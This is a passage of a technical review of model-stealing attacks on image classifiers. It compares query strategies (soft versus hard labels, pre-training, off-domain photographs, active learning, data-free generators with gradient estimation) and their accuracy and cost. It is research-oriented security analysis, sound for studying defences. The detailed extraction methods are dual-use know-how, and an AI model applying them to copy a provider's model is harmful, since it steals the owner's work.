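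The hybrids had a weaker effect on some attacks that used text, probably because the second model takes over only when the original has low confidence. If the original classifies a strange piece of text with high confidence, the attacker still gets the original's real answer.

Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker facing such a victim must be able to recognise inputs from the task domain. An attacker without labels may still be able to do this. Recognising that a photograph shows a bird is much easier than naming the species, so the victim's answers would still be useful.

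The experiment also deliberately changes the victim, so it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers behave like hybrids. A provider could do the same, and *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes giving wrong answers to low-confidence queries, such as cat photographs sent to a dog-breed classifier.

### Soft labels and hard labels

If the victim returns only its top class (a hard label), the attacker no longer gets equations. A hard label of "sparrow" shows that the sparrow's score beat the other 199 scores, but not by how much. This should matter most for unrelated photographs. A clear picture of a wren may get 99% for "wren", so its hard label loses little information. For a picture of a sofa, the model spreads its probabilities over many species, and the hard label discards nearly all of that information.

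Atli, Szyller and colleagues reproduced Knockoff Nets in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* and compared the two kinds of label on all five of their victim models.

| Victim's task | Classes | Copy's accuracy, soft labels | Copy's accuracy, hard labels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 36.8 |
| Caltech objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 17.5 |
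| Retina scans | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 4.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.8 |

Atli and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of classes, since a hard label provides relatively less information when there are more classes. The two largest losses fit this explanation, but CIFAR-10 does not. The CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign copy lost less than one point with 43 classes. Atli and colleagues also describe the CIFAR-10 loss as low or zero, which is inconsistent with the 17.5 points they report.

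The sizes of these losses are also uncertain, because several soft-label copies were much less accurate in this test than in the main experiment. The CIFAR-10 copy, for example, was 71.1% accurate, compared with 88.2% in the main experiment, and Atli and colleagues do not explain the difference. Other attackers have since reached more than 80% on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and only 30,000 off-domain photographs, so 53.6% is probably not the highest accuracy that hard labels allow.

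The direction of the effect is much better established. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and soft labels gave better copies than hard labels in every paper that compared the two.

Many commercial services offer something in between. Atli and colleagues mention Clarifai, which returned its top ten labels, and Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to 20 from a list of more than 10,000. They expected attacks on such services to work less well. For the bird classifier, ten probabilities would still give nine equations per photograph, but all nine would concern only the ten species with the highest scores.

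### Reaching every class

The queries must also produce answers that cover every class. With hard labels, the substitute cannot learn a species that is never the top answer, because that species is missing from the attacker's training set. Soft labels help somewhat, because every answer includes a probability for every species. But the usual training loss weights each class by the victim's probability for it, so a species that gets 0.01% in every answer has hardly any influence on training.

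How many examples of a class an attacker collects depends on how often the victim assigns unrelated photographs to it. If this happens for a share $q$ of the photographs, then $B$ queries yield $qB$ examples on average, and the chance of getting none is

$$(1-q)^B \approx e^{-qB}.$$

Suppose the bird classifier labels one photograph in 50,000 "western grebe". An attacker who sends 100,000 photographs will get two grebe labels on average and has a 14% chance of getting none. Sending more photographs from the same collection solves this problem as long as $q$ is above zero. If the victim would not label any photograph in the collection a grebe, the attacker needs a different collection. This seems to be why random coloured pixels failed against the Copycat victims.

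Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker with too few examples of some classes could remove some of the images on which the victim was least confident. This might be a mistake for an attacker with soft labels, because low-confidence answers carry information about many classes at once.

### Shared pre-training

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some early attacks succeeded because both the victim and the substitute had been pre-trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues had already tested attacks on two small networks, with five and nine layers, that they had trained from scratch. The substitutes were still pre-trained networks, either ResNet-34 or the older VGG16, and the attacker still used ImageNet photographs and soft labels.

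| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy of ResNet-34 copy | Accuracy of VGG16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, five layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

On traffic signs, the ResNet-34 copy's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 54.5% when the victim was small. The small victim was less accurate too, but this explains only a little of the drop, because the copy reached 60% of its victim's accuracy, down from 97%.

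A mismatch in architecture can't explain most of it either. A VGG16 copy of a pre-trained ResNet-34 kept 92% of the victim's accuracy on traffic signs and 88% on CIFAR-10. Pre-training is therefore the most likely cause. But the small victims also had far fewer layers, and Atli and colleagues trained them with a different optimisation method, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

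Oliynyk and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that training a victim from scratch does not protect it. They used two ResNet-34 victims for CIFAR-10, one trained from scratch and one pre-trained on ImageNet. With 45,000 original images and hard labels, a pre-trained ResNet-18 copied both well. It reached 95.3% accuracy and 93.4% fidelity against the victim trained from scratch, and 95.4% on both measures against the pre-trained one.

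The difference in queries can explain the disagreement. Oliynyk and colleagues sent original, in-domain or artificial pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but no off-domain photographs. An accurate victim labels a picture of a horse as a horse however its owner trained it, so the substitute can learn the task even if its features differ from the victim's. A traffic-sign model has no correct answer for a picture of a sofa, so its answer depends on its own features, and a substitute with similar features can make better use of that answer.

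Some of their other results fit this explanation. When they trained a small substitute, SimpleNet, from scratch on original images, its fidelity was 91.4% against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 90.3% against the pre-trained one, a gap of about one point. With artificial images instead, the fidelities were 68.3% and 51.0%, a gap of 17 points. So a mismatch in pre-training lowered fidelity only slightly when the queries came from the victim's own distribution, and far more when they did not. Neither group tested the explanation directly by sending off-domain photographs to both of these ResNet-34 victims.

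Shared pre-training also seems to help a substitute reproduce the victim's mistakes, which matters most to an attacker who wants fidelity. In another test, Oliynyk and colleagues gave a pre-trained ResNet-34 substitute 45,000 original images. It matched about 98% of each victim's correct answers. It also matched 51% of the pre-trained victim's errors, but only 21% of those made by the victim trained from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that similar training leads to similar mistakes.

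Knowing the victim's exact architecture seems less important. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to choose a substitute model that suits their data rather than one that matches the victim. When the victim was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the smaller ResNet-18 made a better copy than another ResNet-34 with 1,000 original images (82.3% accuracy versus 79.4%), but ResNet-34 was better with 45,000. Shafran and colleagues also found that the victim's size had little effect on their results.

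### Victims built on stronger pre-trained models

Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, asked whether the larger pre-trained models now in common use make theft easier. They compared ResNets pre-trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with vision transformers (ViTs), a newer type of network they call foundation models, pre-trained on a collection of 14 million. The victim models classified CIFAR-10 images, 67 kinds of indoor scene, or 256 kinds of object from a Caltech dataset.

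The attacker sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to each victim and received hard labels. The substitute was ViT-L/16, the largest of the transformers, and Raj and Varma trained only its last layer. They prepared the victims in two ways, by training either the last layer alone or all layers. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Victim | Accuracy, last layer trained | Copy's fidelity | Accuracy, all layers trained | Copy's fidelity |
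|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.7% | 73.2% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.0% | 77.9% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.4% | 82.3% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.1% | 91.1% | 98.3% | 91.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.6% | 94.3% | – | – |

Raj and Varma conclude that victims built on foundation models are easier to steal, emphasising the contrast between 94.3% for ViT-L/16 and 73.2% for ResNet-18. They found that the features of the larger transformers already separated the ten CIFAR-10 classes before any training on CIFAR-10. They hypothesise that such a victim relies mostly on features anyone can download, which leaves the attacker only the last layer to copy. This is close to the ideal case in the equations above.

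Matching features are not enough if the features are weak. When Raj and Varma used one ResNet-18 to copy another, with only the last layers trained in both, fidelity was just 69.4%.

But the contrast Raj and Varma emphasise partly reflects how accurate the victims were. With only its last layer trained, the ResNet-18 victim got almost a fifth of the test images wrong, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that substitutes copy errors much less reliably than correct answers. When Raj and Varma trained all layers, the ResNet victims became nearly as accurate as the transformers, and the gap in fidelity almost disappeared. For indoor scenes, though, the transformers remained easier to copy (54% to 56% fidelity, against 41% to 49% for the ResNets), and for Caltech objects the results were mixed. So the claim holds best for owners who train only the last layer, which Raj and Varma describe as an increasingly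 popular practice with foundation models.

The evidence that a strong pre-trained model helps the attacker is more consistent, at least when the victim is also large. When the victim was a ViT-B/16 that classified indoor scenes and had only its last layer trained, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 25.4% fidelity and a ViT-L/16 substitute reached 46.8%. Against smaller victims, the ResNet-34 substitute sometimes matched or beat the transformers.

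Even the best substitute matched its victim poorly on the harder tasks. When both models were ViT-L/16, fidelity was 60.5% for indoor scenes and 62.9% for Caltech objects, compared with 94.3% for CIFAR-10. Raj and Varma set aside a tenth of the 5,000 photographs for tuning, which left an average of about 18 per Caltech class and 450 per CIFAR-10 class.

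## How many more queries does unrelated data cost?

To measure how many more queries unrelated data requires, researchers must give attackers with different data the same query budget. In Copycat's comparison the budgets were unequal, because the off-domain attacker had at least eleven times as many images as the in-domain attacker. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues compared original and in-domain data under equal budgets, using hard labels and testing five sizes from 1,000 to 45,000 queries.

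### Original and in-domain images at equal budgets

The victims in this test classify CIFAR-10 images. One attacker sent them images from CIFAR-10's training set, and another sent images from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. The table shows the fidelity of a pre-trained ResNet-18 substitute to a ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, when the attacker picks images at random.

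| Queries | Original data | In-domain data | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 11.0 |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 6.3 |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 4.9 |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 3.8 |

Original data gave the better copy at every budget. The difference in fidelity shrinks as the budget grows, but for this pair of models, an attacker still needs five or six times as many in-domain queries to match the original data. About 5,000 in-domain queries match 1,000 original ones. Matching 5,000 original queries takes between 20,000 and 45,000 in-domain ones, or about 30,000 if we interpolate on a logarithmic scale. Even 45,000 in-domain queries did not match 10,000 original ones. The extra queries are a small handicap if each one costs a tenth of a cent.

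The number of in-domain queries an attacker needs to match a given number of original ones depends on the victim. By the same interpolation, matching 5,000 original queries takes just under 20,000 in-domain queries against the pre-trained ResNet-34, the most accurate victim, and nearly 40,000 against SimpleNet, the least accurate.

The number of extra queries also varies with the substitute model. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a ResNet-34 substitute needs only about 15,000 in-domain queries to match its own result with 5,000 original ones, and a SimpleNet substitute needs about 12,000. With 5,000 original images, SimpleNet reached only 73.6% fidelity and was still improving quickly, so it could catch up with relatively few extra queries. Its low figure therefore doesn't mean that it makes better use of in-domain images. A pre-trained ResNet-18 starts much higher and improves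 slowly, so it needs many more queries to make up each percentage point of fidelity.

### CIFAR-10 images inside the in-domain set

CINIC-10 contains all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and 210,000 ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size. Oliynyk and colleagues do not say whether they removed the CIFAR-10 images or how they picked their 50,000 images. If they picked at random and removed nothing, about 22% of the in-domain queries were original data.

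This could account for much of the result. A random 5,000 images from CINIC-10 would include about 1,100 from CIFAR-10, and a random 45,000 would include 10,000. In the table, 1,000 original images alone give 82.5% fidelity and 10,000 give 91.0%, while the in-domain samples of 5,000 and 45,000 gave 82.2% and 89.6%. The ImageNet pictures may therefore have added nothing, and the exchange rate may only reflect the share of CIFAR-10 images in CINIC-10.

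The ImageNet pictures probably did help, since the SimpleNet substitute reached 63.9% fidelity with 5,000 CINIC-10 images but only 51.0% with 1,000 original ones. Still, an attacker whose images come from an entirely separate source would probably do worse. CINIC-10 also includes CIFAR-10's test images, and if any of them were among the queries, they would have raised the in-domain scores. Both overlaps would make in-domain data look better than it is, so the five-to-one ratio is best treated as a minimum.

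### Off-domain photographs

Oliynyk and colleagues collected off-domain attacks on CIFAR-10 victims. Among those using fewer than 40,000 hard-label queries, Jindal and colleagues (2024) reached the highest fidelity, 84.1%, with 30,000 queries. Based on the table above, roughly 1,500 original or 8,500 in-domain queries would give the same fidelity. This suggests that an attacker needs about twenty off-domain queries to replace each original one.

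This rate is much less certain than the one for in-domain data because the victims and methods differ. Jindal and colleagues attacked a slightly less accurate victim (92.2%, compared with 93.6%). They also used several substitute models to choose the most useful photographs, while the images behind the table were random. A simpler off-domain attack would probably have needed more queries.

These results depend heavily on the attack method. With about 8,000 hard-label queries, off-domain attacks in the collection range from 32.2% to 71.5% fidelity. The lowest figure comes from Yan and colleagues (2023), who reached 59.9% when they used the same number of queries from original data. Both copies were poor, so the experiment gives little indication of how many off-domain queries a competent attacker would need.

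### Adding unrelated images to a few original ones

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* tests whether an attacker who has some of the victim's training images should also send unrelated ones. The victim was a CIFAR-10 model with 95.5% accuracy that returned soft labels. Each attacker had some share of the training images and could send up to 50,000 queries, which equals the number of images in the full training set. One group of attackers used their remaining queries on other images, such as photographs of house numbers. The other group sent only the training images they had.

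An attacker who had 1% of the original data (500 images) and added 49,500 photographs of house numbers got a copy with 75.3% accuracy. An attacker who sent 5,000 original images and nothing else reached 79.2%. Adding 49,500 house numbers therefore helped less than adding 4,500 original images would have, so it took more than eleven house numbers to match one original image. The ratio would probably be higher with hard labels, which cut the accuracy of the mixed attack to 68.1%.

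Shafran and colleagues report that extra queries improved the 1% attacker's result by "up to 50%". They don't say whether this means percentage points, or which kind of query produced the largest gain. Their comparison includes an attack with 20 million artificial queries, so the figure may not apply to ordinary photographs.

At the other extreme, when an attacker had half of the original data, the copy was already 92.1% accurate, and filling the other half of the budget with unrelated images added at most 1.4%. Shafran and colleagues also varied the number of extra queries and found diminishing returns.

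Shafran and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Knockoff Nets victims for birds, indoor scenes and Caltech objects, with ImageNet photographs as the filler. Again, the extra queries helped mainly when the attacker had little original data. The benefit was clearest for scenes and objects, which they attribute to those images' similarity to ImageNet. All these tests measured accuracy, not fidelity.

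### Richer and simpler images

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attackers should also consider how complex their images are. To estimate complexity, they tested each substitute on 5,000 images held back from the attacker's collection and on CIFAR-10's test set, which represents the victim's task. If a substitute scored lower on the attacker's images, they considered those images more complex.

The experiments used CINIC-10 and pictures from an image generator. The table shows fidelity, after 45,000 queries, to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

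| Attacker's images | Fidelity on the attacker's own images | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 77.9% | 89.6% |
| Generated pictures | 92.9% | 77.3% |

Without another test set, an attacker would underestimate the copy's quality when using CINIC-10 and greatly overestimate it when using generated pictures. The richer images also produced the better copy, so Oliynyk and colleagues recommend complex data.

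The evidence for that advice is weak because it comes from comparing only one richer collection with one simpler one. CINIC-10 also consists of real photographs, possibly including some of the victim's own training images, so the two collections differ in more than complexity. The original data still produced better copies than the richer data did.

The rule is also hard for an attacker to apply. If a copy scores 78% on the attacker's own images, those images may be demanding or the copy may be bad, and the attacker needs test images from the victim's task to find out which. It is safer to conclude only that a high score on simple, uniform images is weak evidence of a good copy.

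### Choosing which photographs to send

Attackers can reduce the number of queries by choosing which photographs to send. The usual method is active learning, which researchers developed to reduce human labelling. It trains a model on a few labelled examples and uses that model to choose which examples to label next. In model stealing, the victim model provides the labels.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, applied this to a pool of 120,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs. With a budget of 10,000 hard-label queries, they set aside 2,000 for tuning the substitute and used 1,000 for a random starting set. They spent the remaining 7,000 in rounds:

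1. The attacker sends the starting set to the victim and trains a substitute on the answers.
2. The attacker runs the substitute on every photograph still in the pool. This uses no queries, because the substitute is on the attacker's own computer.
3. A selection rule uses the substitute's predictions to pick the next batch.
4. The attacker sends that batch to the victim and adds the answers to the training set.
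5. The attacker trains a new substitute from scratch on everything collected so far, and returns to step 2.

One selection rule picks the photographs about which the substitute is least certain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the substitute's probabilities,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k F_A(x)_k \log F_A(x)_k.$$

If a substitute for the bird classifier assigns a photograph a 50% probability of being each of two species, the entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.06 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. In the second case, the victim's answer would probably do little to improve the substitute.

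This rule can pick many near-duplicates that confuse the substitute in the same way. Another rule, called K-center, avoids this by choosing the photograph whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of any photograph already sent:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \min_{x' \in \text{sent}} \lVert F_A(x) - F_A(x') \rVert^2.$$

Pal and colleagues also calculated how much they would have to change each photograph to change the substitute's answer. If a small change is enough, the photograph is close to a border between classes. Their combined rule shortlists these photographs, then uses K-center to pick a varied set from the shortlist. The table compares the rule's fidelity with that of random selection.

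| Victim's task | Selection | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 30,000 queries | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random | 91.6% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| | Combined rule | 95.4% | 97.7% | 98.2% | |
| Traffic signs | Random | 67.7% | 79.5% | 83.8% | 93.7% |
| | Combined rule | 70.8% | 84.3% | 86.7% | |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| | Combined rule | 61.5% | 73.5% | 78.4% | |

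The savings depend heavily on the task. For traffic signs, 20,000 selected photographs did slightly better than 30,000 random ones. For CIFAR-10, 20,000 selected photographs did only about as well as 22,500 random ones, and at 10,000 queries the combined rule did worse than random selection. Pal and colleagues say that 30% of the pool gives fidelity comparable to the whole pool. This is true for digits, but the CIFAR-10 copy was still more than six points behind. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture in these tests.

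### Marich and later selection methods

Karmakar and Basu (2023) tried to use fewer queries in *Marich*, again with hard labels. In each round, their program first picks the images with the highest entropy. It then groups them by how their entropy would change if the image changed slightly, and keeps a varied subset. Finally, it sends the victim the images from that subset that are closest to the earlier queries on which the substitute and the victim disagreed most.

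Marich sent 8,429 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 victim that was 91.8% accurate. The resulting copy was 56.1% accurate, compared with about 42% for the best competing selection rule. This is a clear improvement, but the copy is still poor. Oliynyk and colleagues list 71.7% for what appears to be the same victim and number of queries, and they do not explain the difference.

Marich did much better on a very simple victim, a logistic regression model that recognises handwritten digits with 90.8% accuracy. With 959 CIFAR-10 photographs, the copy reached 86.8% accuracy according to the paper's text, or 81.1% according to its table. With 1,863 images of handwritten letters, it reached only 74.0%. The photographs gave a better copy with about half as many queries, even though letters look far more like digits than trucks and frogs do.

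This is probably because the victim model is simple. Logistic regression has straight decision boundaries, and queries from anywhere in the input space can help reveal them. Photographs also vary in every pixel, while letters leave many pixels blank. The result is therefore a poor guide to attacks on deep networks.

More recent results suggest that selection also helps slightly with matching data. Oliynyk and colleagues tested a faster version of the combined rule from ActiveThief and two methods that also send slightly altered images. In attacks on the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, optimisation raised fidelity over random selection by 0.5 to 1.7 points for original data and by 0.4 to 1.3 points for in-domain data.

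With optimisation, 20,000 in-domain queries gave 88.7% fidelity, about the same as 5,000 random queries from the original data. If only the in-domain attacker optimises, they therefore need about four queries for each original one, down from about six. But an attacker with original data can also optimise, and reached 89.2% fidelity with 5,000 queries. The in-domain attacker would then again need well over 20,000 queries to match that.

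Research on ordinary active learning points to similarly modest gains. Shafran and colleagues cite studies in which the best methods improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by up to 7% with a twentieth of the training data, and by up to 5% with a tenth. They argue that access to original data matters more than the rule for choosing queries.

### Are some images valuable for every victim?

If some images were especially informative whatever the victim's task, attackers could collect them once and use them in every attack. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, tested this with a measure from game theory called the Shapley value. For an image $z$ in a labelled dataset $D$ of $N$ images, it is proportional to

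$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}\big[U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)\big],$$

where $U(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$. The formula averages how much accuracy improves when $z$ joins each possible subset. Computing it exactly would require training an impossible number of models, so Wen and colleagues used a fast approximation based on a simple classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours.

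Querying a CIFAR-10 victim with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a copy with 53.8% accuracy when the images were the most valuable ones, and 33.3% when they were the least valuable. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 19.3% and 9.3%. Both sets of images were nearly balanced across classes, so more even class coverage does not explain the difference.

When Wen and colleagues queried the CIFAR-10 victim with faces or Tiny ImageNet pictures instead, images that were informative for a different task were no more useful than the others. Choosing images by how informative they are for one task therefore seems unlikely to produce a universal set of good queries.

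Even for matching data, the benefit is smaller than these numbers suggest, because Wen and colleagues compared the best images with the worst, and a random selection would presumably fall between them. Their method also needs correctly labelled images, which most attackers lack. The choice of substitute model can matter more than the choice of images. With 1,000 random original images, the pre-trained ResNet-18 in *Attackers Can Do Better* reached 82.3% accuracy, far above what the most valuable images achieved in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

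### What selection cannot supply

Selection only helps an attacker make better use of the images in the pool, so once the attacker has sent the whole pool to the victim, every selection rule produces the same training set. In ActiveThief, sending all 120,000 ImageNet photographs to the CIFAR-10 victim gave 85.0% fidelity. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, 10,000 random in-domain images gave 84.7%, though with a different victim and a pre-trained substitute.

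A poor pool lowers this limit. When Pal and colleagues replaced ImageNet with the less varied CIFAR-10, the copies were consistently worse. Random noise failed here, as it did against the Copycat victims. With 100,000 noise images, the copy of the CIFAR-10 model agreed with its victim 10.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten classes would.

Even a varied pool may lack a detail that the victim relies on. Suppose the bird classifier distinguishes two species of tern mainly by bill colour. A substitute may give the two species similar probabilities for a photograph of a white kite against a blue sky, and an active-learning program would then send that photograph to the victim. The victim's answer would show which tern the kite resembles more, but not how bill colour affects the classification. The attacker probably needs pictures of terns to copy that distinction.

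## What if the attacker has no real data?

In the extreme case, the attacker has no photographs and knows only the input format, such as colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The simplest queries are then random pixels. These failed against the Copycat victims and in ActiveThief, but they don't fail on every task. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, sent random noise to four victims that returned soft labels. The copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 10.0% accuracy, the same as guessing, but the copies reached 18.6% for traffic signs, 37.6% for clothing and 77.7% for house numbers. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, got above 84% for house numbers, and they suggest that digits are easier for a network to learn.

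Noise probably does badly on harder tasks because a network extracts nearly the same features from every noise image. The early layers of an image classifier respond to patterns in small patches, and patches of random pixels have the same statistics in every noise image. The attacker therefore gets nearly the same answer to every query.

### How often does a random input hit the task domain?

Shafran and colleagues estimated how often a random input falls in the task domain by giving victim models random inputs and counting those the models classified with more than 90% confidence. Their estimates were 0.00001% for CIFAR-10 models and 0.01% for the text task MNLI.

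With the victims' ordinary confidence, 59% of random images and 45% of random texts counted as hits. The tiny percentages appeared only when Shafran and colleagues halved the victims' scores before computing the confidence, as they did for their hybrid victims. Halving the scores doesn't change whether an input belongs to the task domain. Under the same rule, 15.9% of genuine CIFAR-10 inputs and 32.8% of genuine MNLI inputs also counted as misses.

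The estimate therefore measures the victim's confidence, not how often noise resembles a real picture. The true rate for images must be far lower. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images, and almost none of them show a recognisable frog or truck. Measuring a rate of one in ten million also takes tens of millions of trials, and the appendix that explains the method gives no sample size.

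Random queries can be useful even when their hit rate is low. Hardly any noise image looks like a house number, but noise alone was enough to make a fairly good copy of the house-number model.

### Training a generator to find disagreements

Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues both replaced random pixels with images from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The generator starts untrained, and the attacker trains it during the attack to produce images on which the victim and the substitute disagree. One round works as follows:

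1. The attacker draws a list of random numbers $r$, and the generator $G$ turns it into an image $x = G(r)$.
2. The victim and the substitute both classify the image, and the attacker measures how far apart their answers are.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to make this disagreement larger.
4. The attacker generates new images, sends them to the victim, and adjusts the substitute's weights to make the disagreement on those images smaller.

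The attacker repeats these steps until the query budget runs out. In symbols, the whole attack is

$$\min_{F_A}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(r))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert v_k(x) - s_k(x) \rvert,$$

where $v_k$ and $s_k$ are the scores that the victim and the substitute give class $k$ before turning them into probabilities. Nothing in this formula makes the images resemble birds or trucks.

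The victim returns probabilities $p_k$ instead of scores, so Truong and colleagues had to recover the scores. The logarithm of a probability equals the score minus a constant that is the same for every class. They found that a victim's scores average almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean removes the constant:

$$v_k \approx \log p_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j.$$

This correction raised the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 copy from 73.2% to 88.1%.

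Kariyappa and colleagues measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities. Truong and colleagues found that its gradient shrinks as the substitute approaches the victim, which leaves less information for training the generator. When they used this divergence instead of their own measure, their CIFAR-10 copy reached only 76.7%.

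### Estimating the missing gradient

To adjust the generator in step 3, the attacker must know how the disagreement changes when each pixel changes. This is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the image. Computing it exactly requires the victim's weights, which the attacker doesn't have. Both attacks therefore estimate it by changing the image slightly and querying the victim again:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d \cdot \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i.$$

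Each $u_i$ is a random direction of length one, $\epsilon$ is a small step (0.001 in both papers), and $d$ is the number of values in the image. If the disagreement grows after a step in one direction, the estimate points that way. The formula multiplies by $d$ because the average over random directions gives only $1/d$ of the true gradient.

The attacker owns the generator, so they can use ordinary backpropagation to turn the estimated gradient for the image into a gradient for the generator's weights. Estimating the gradient for those weights directly would take far more queries, because a generator can have millions of weights while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

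The attack can work with a very rough gradient estimate. With a single direction ($m = 1$), the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, although it always points in a direction that increases disagreement. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 10 million queries using one direction, and needed 20 million to reach it using ten. But when they reversed the single-direction estimate at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

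Kariyappa and colleagues instead found that ten directions worked better than one or twenty in their CIFAR-10 tests.

### The price of having no data

Each image in a generator step costs $m + 1$ queries, one for the image itself and one for each altered version. Each image in a substitute step costs one. With $B$ images per step, $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ substitute steps, one round therefore costs

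$$B\,\big[n_G(m+1) + n_S\big]$$

queries. The table applies this formula to the CIFAR-10 attacks.

| | Truong and colleagues | Kariyappa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per step | 256 | 128 |
| Generator steps per round | 1 | 1 |
| Directions per estimate | 1 | 10 |
| Substitute steps per round | 5 | 5 |
| Queries per round | 1,792 | 2,048 |
| Share of queries spent on the substitute | 71% | 31% |
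| Query budget | 20 million | 30 million |
| Rounds | about 11,200 | about 14,600 |
| Victim's accuracy | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| Copy's accuracy | 88.1% | 89.9% |

Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, 400 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set. Another ten million queries raised the copy's accuracy by less than two points, to 89.9%. Copying a house-number classifier took far fewer queries. After two million, the copy was 95.2% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the victim.

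These budgets exclude the queries an attacker would spend finding good training settings, and Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. They also tried to reproduce MAZE from its description after its inventors declined to share their code, but reached at most 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Making 20 million queries would cost $20,000 at Microsoft's price of one dollar per thousand. Shafran and colleagues calculate that a company could have all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images labelled for about $2,400, so the attack saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. A similar attack, ES Attack, is much more expensive. Oliynyk and colleagues report that its inventors estimated a cost of $360,000 on Amazon's service. The number of queries matters much less if the victim model runs on a device the attacker owns, because the queries are then free.

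The missing gradient is only a small part of why the attack needs so many queries. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave their attacker the true gradient, accuracy rose by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets, and the difference almost vanished at 30 million queries. *MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack on services that return gradients to explain their predictions, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate them. Oliynyk and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 results as 72.1% accuracy after one million queries and 90.4% after ten million. This attack takes fewer queries than estimating the gradient, but still far more than sending real photographs.

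Kariyappa and colleagues also compared their generator with Knockoff Nets, using real images from another dataset.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Copy from 30 million generator queries | Copy from real images | Source of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.0% | 82.9% | 47.3% | Handwritten digits |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% | CIFAR-10 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% | CIFAR-10 |
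| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 82.6% | CIFAR-100 |

The real datasets have only 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. For traffic signs, 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles gave a slightly better copy than 30 million generator queries. The generator gave a clearly better copy for clothing, where the real images were digits, which vary little and look nothing like clothes. An attacker who can download a varied image collection therefore has little reason to attack without real data.

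Even a few matching images help. When Kariyappa and colleagues added 100 images from the victim's training set to their attack, it needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

### Hard labels and smaller budgets

The gradient estimate fails when the victim returns only hard labels. Changing an image by a thousandth almost never changes its top class, so the attacker sees no difference in output from which to estimate the gradient.

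Later attacks avoid the problem by training the generator without the victim's gradient. According to *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), the DFMS-HL attack trains the generator to imitate artificial pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, and to produce images that the substitute assigns evenly across the classes. Another attack, DisGUIDE, uses more than one substitute and trains its generator on the differences between their predictions, according to *CaBaGe* (2024). Because the attacker owns the substitutes, they can compute the exact gradient without querying the victim.

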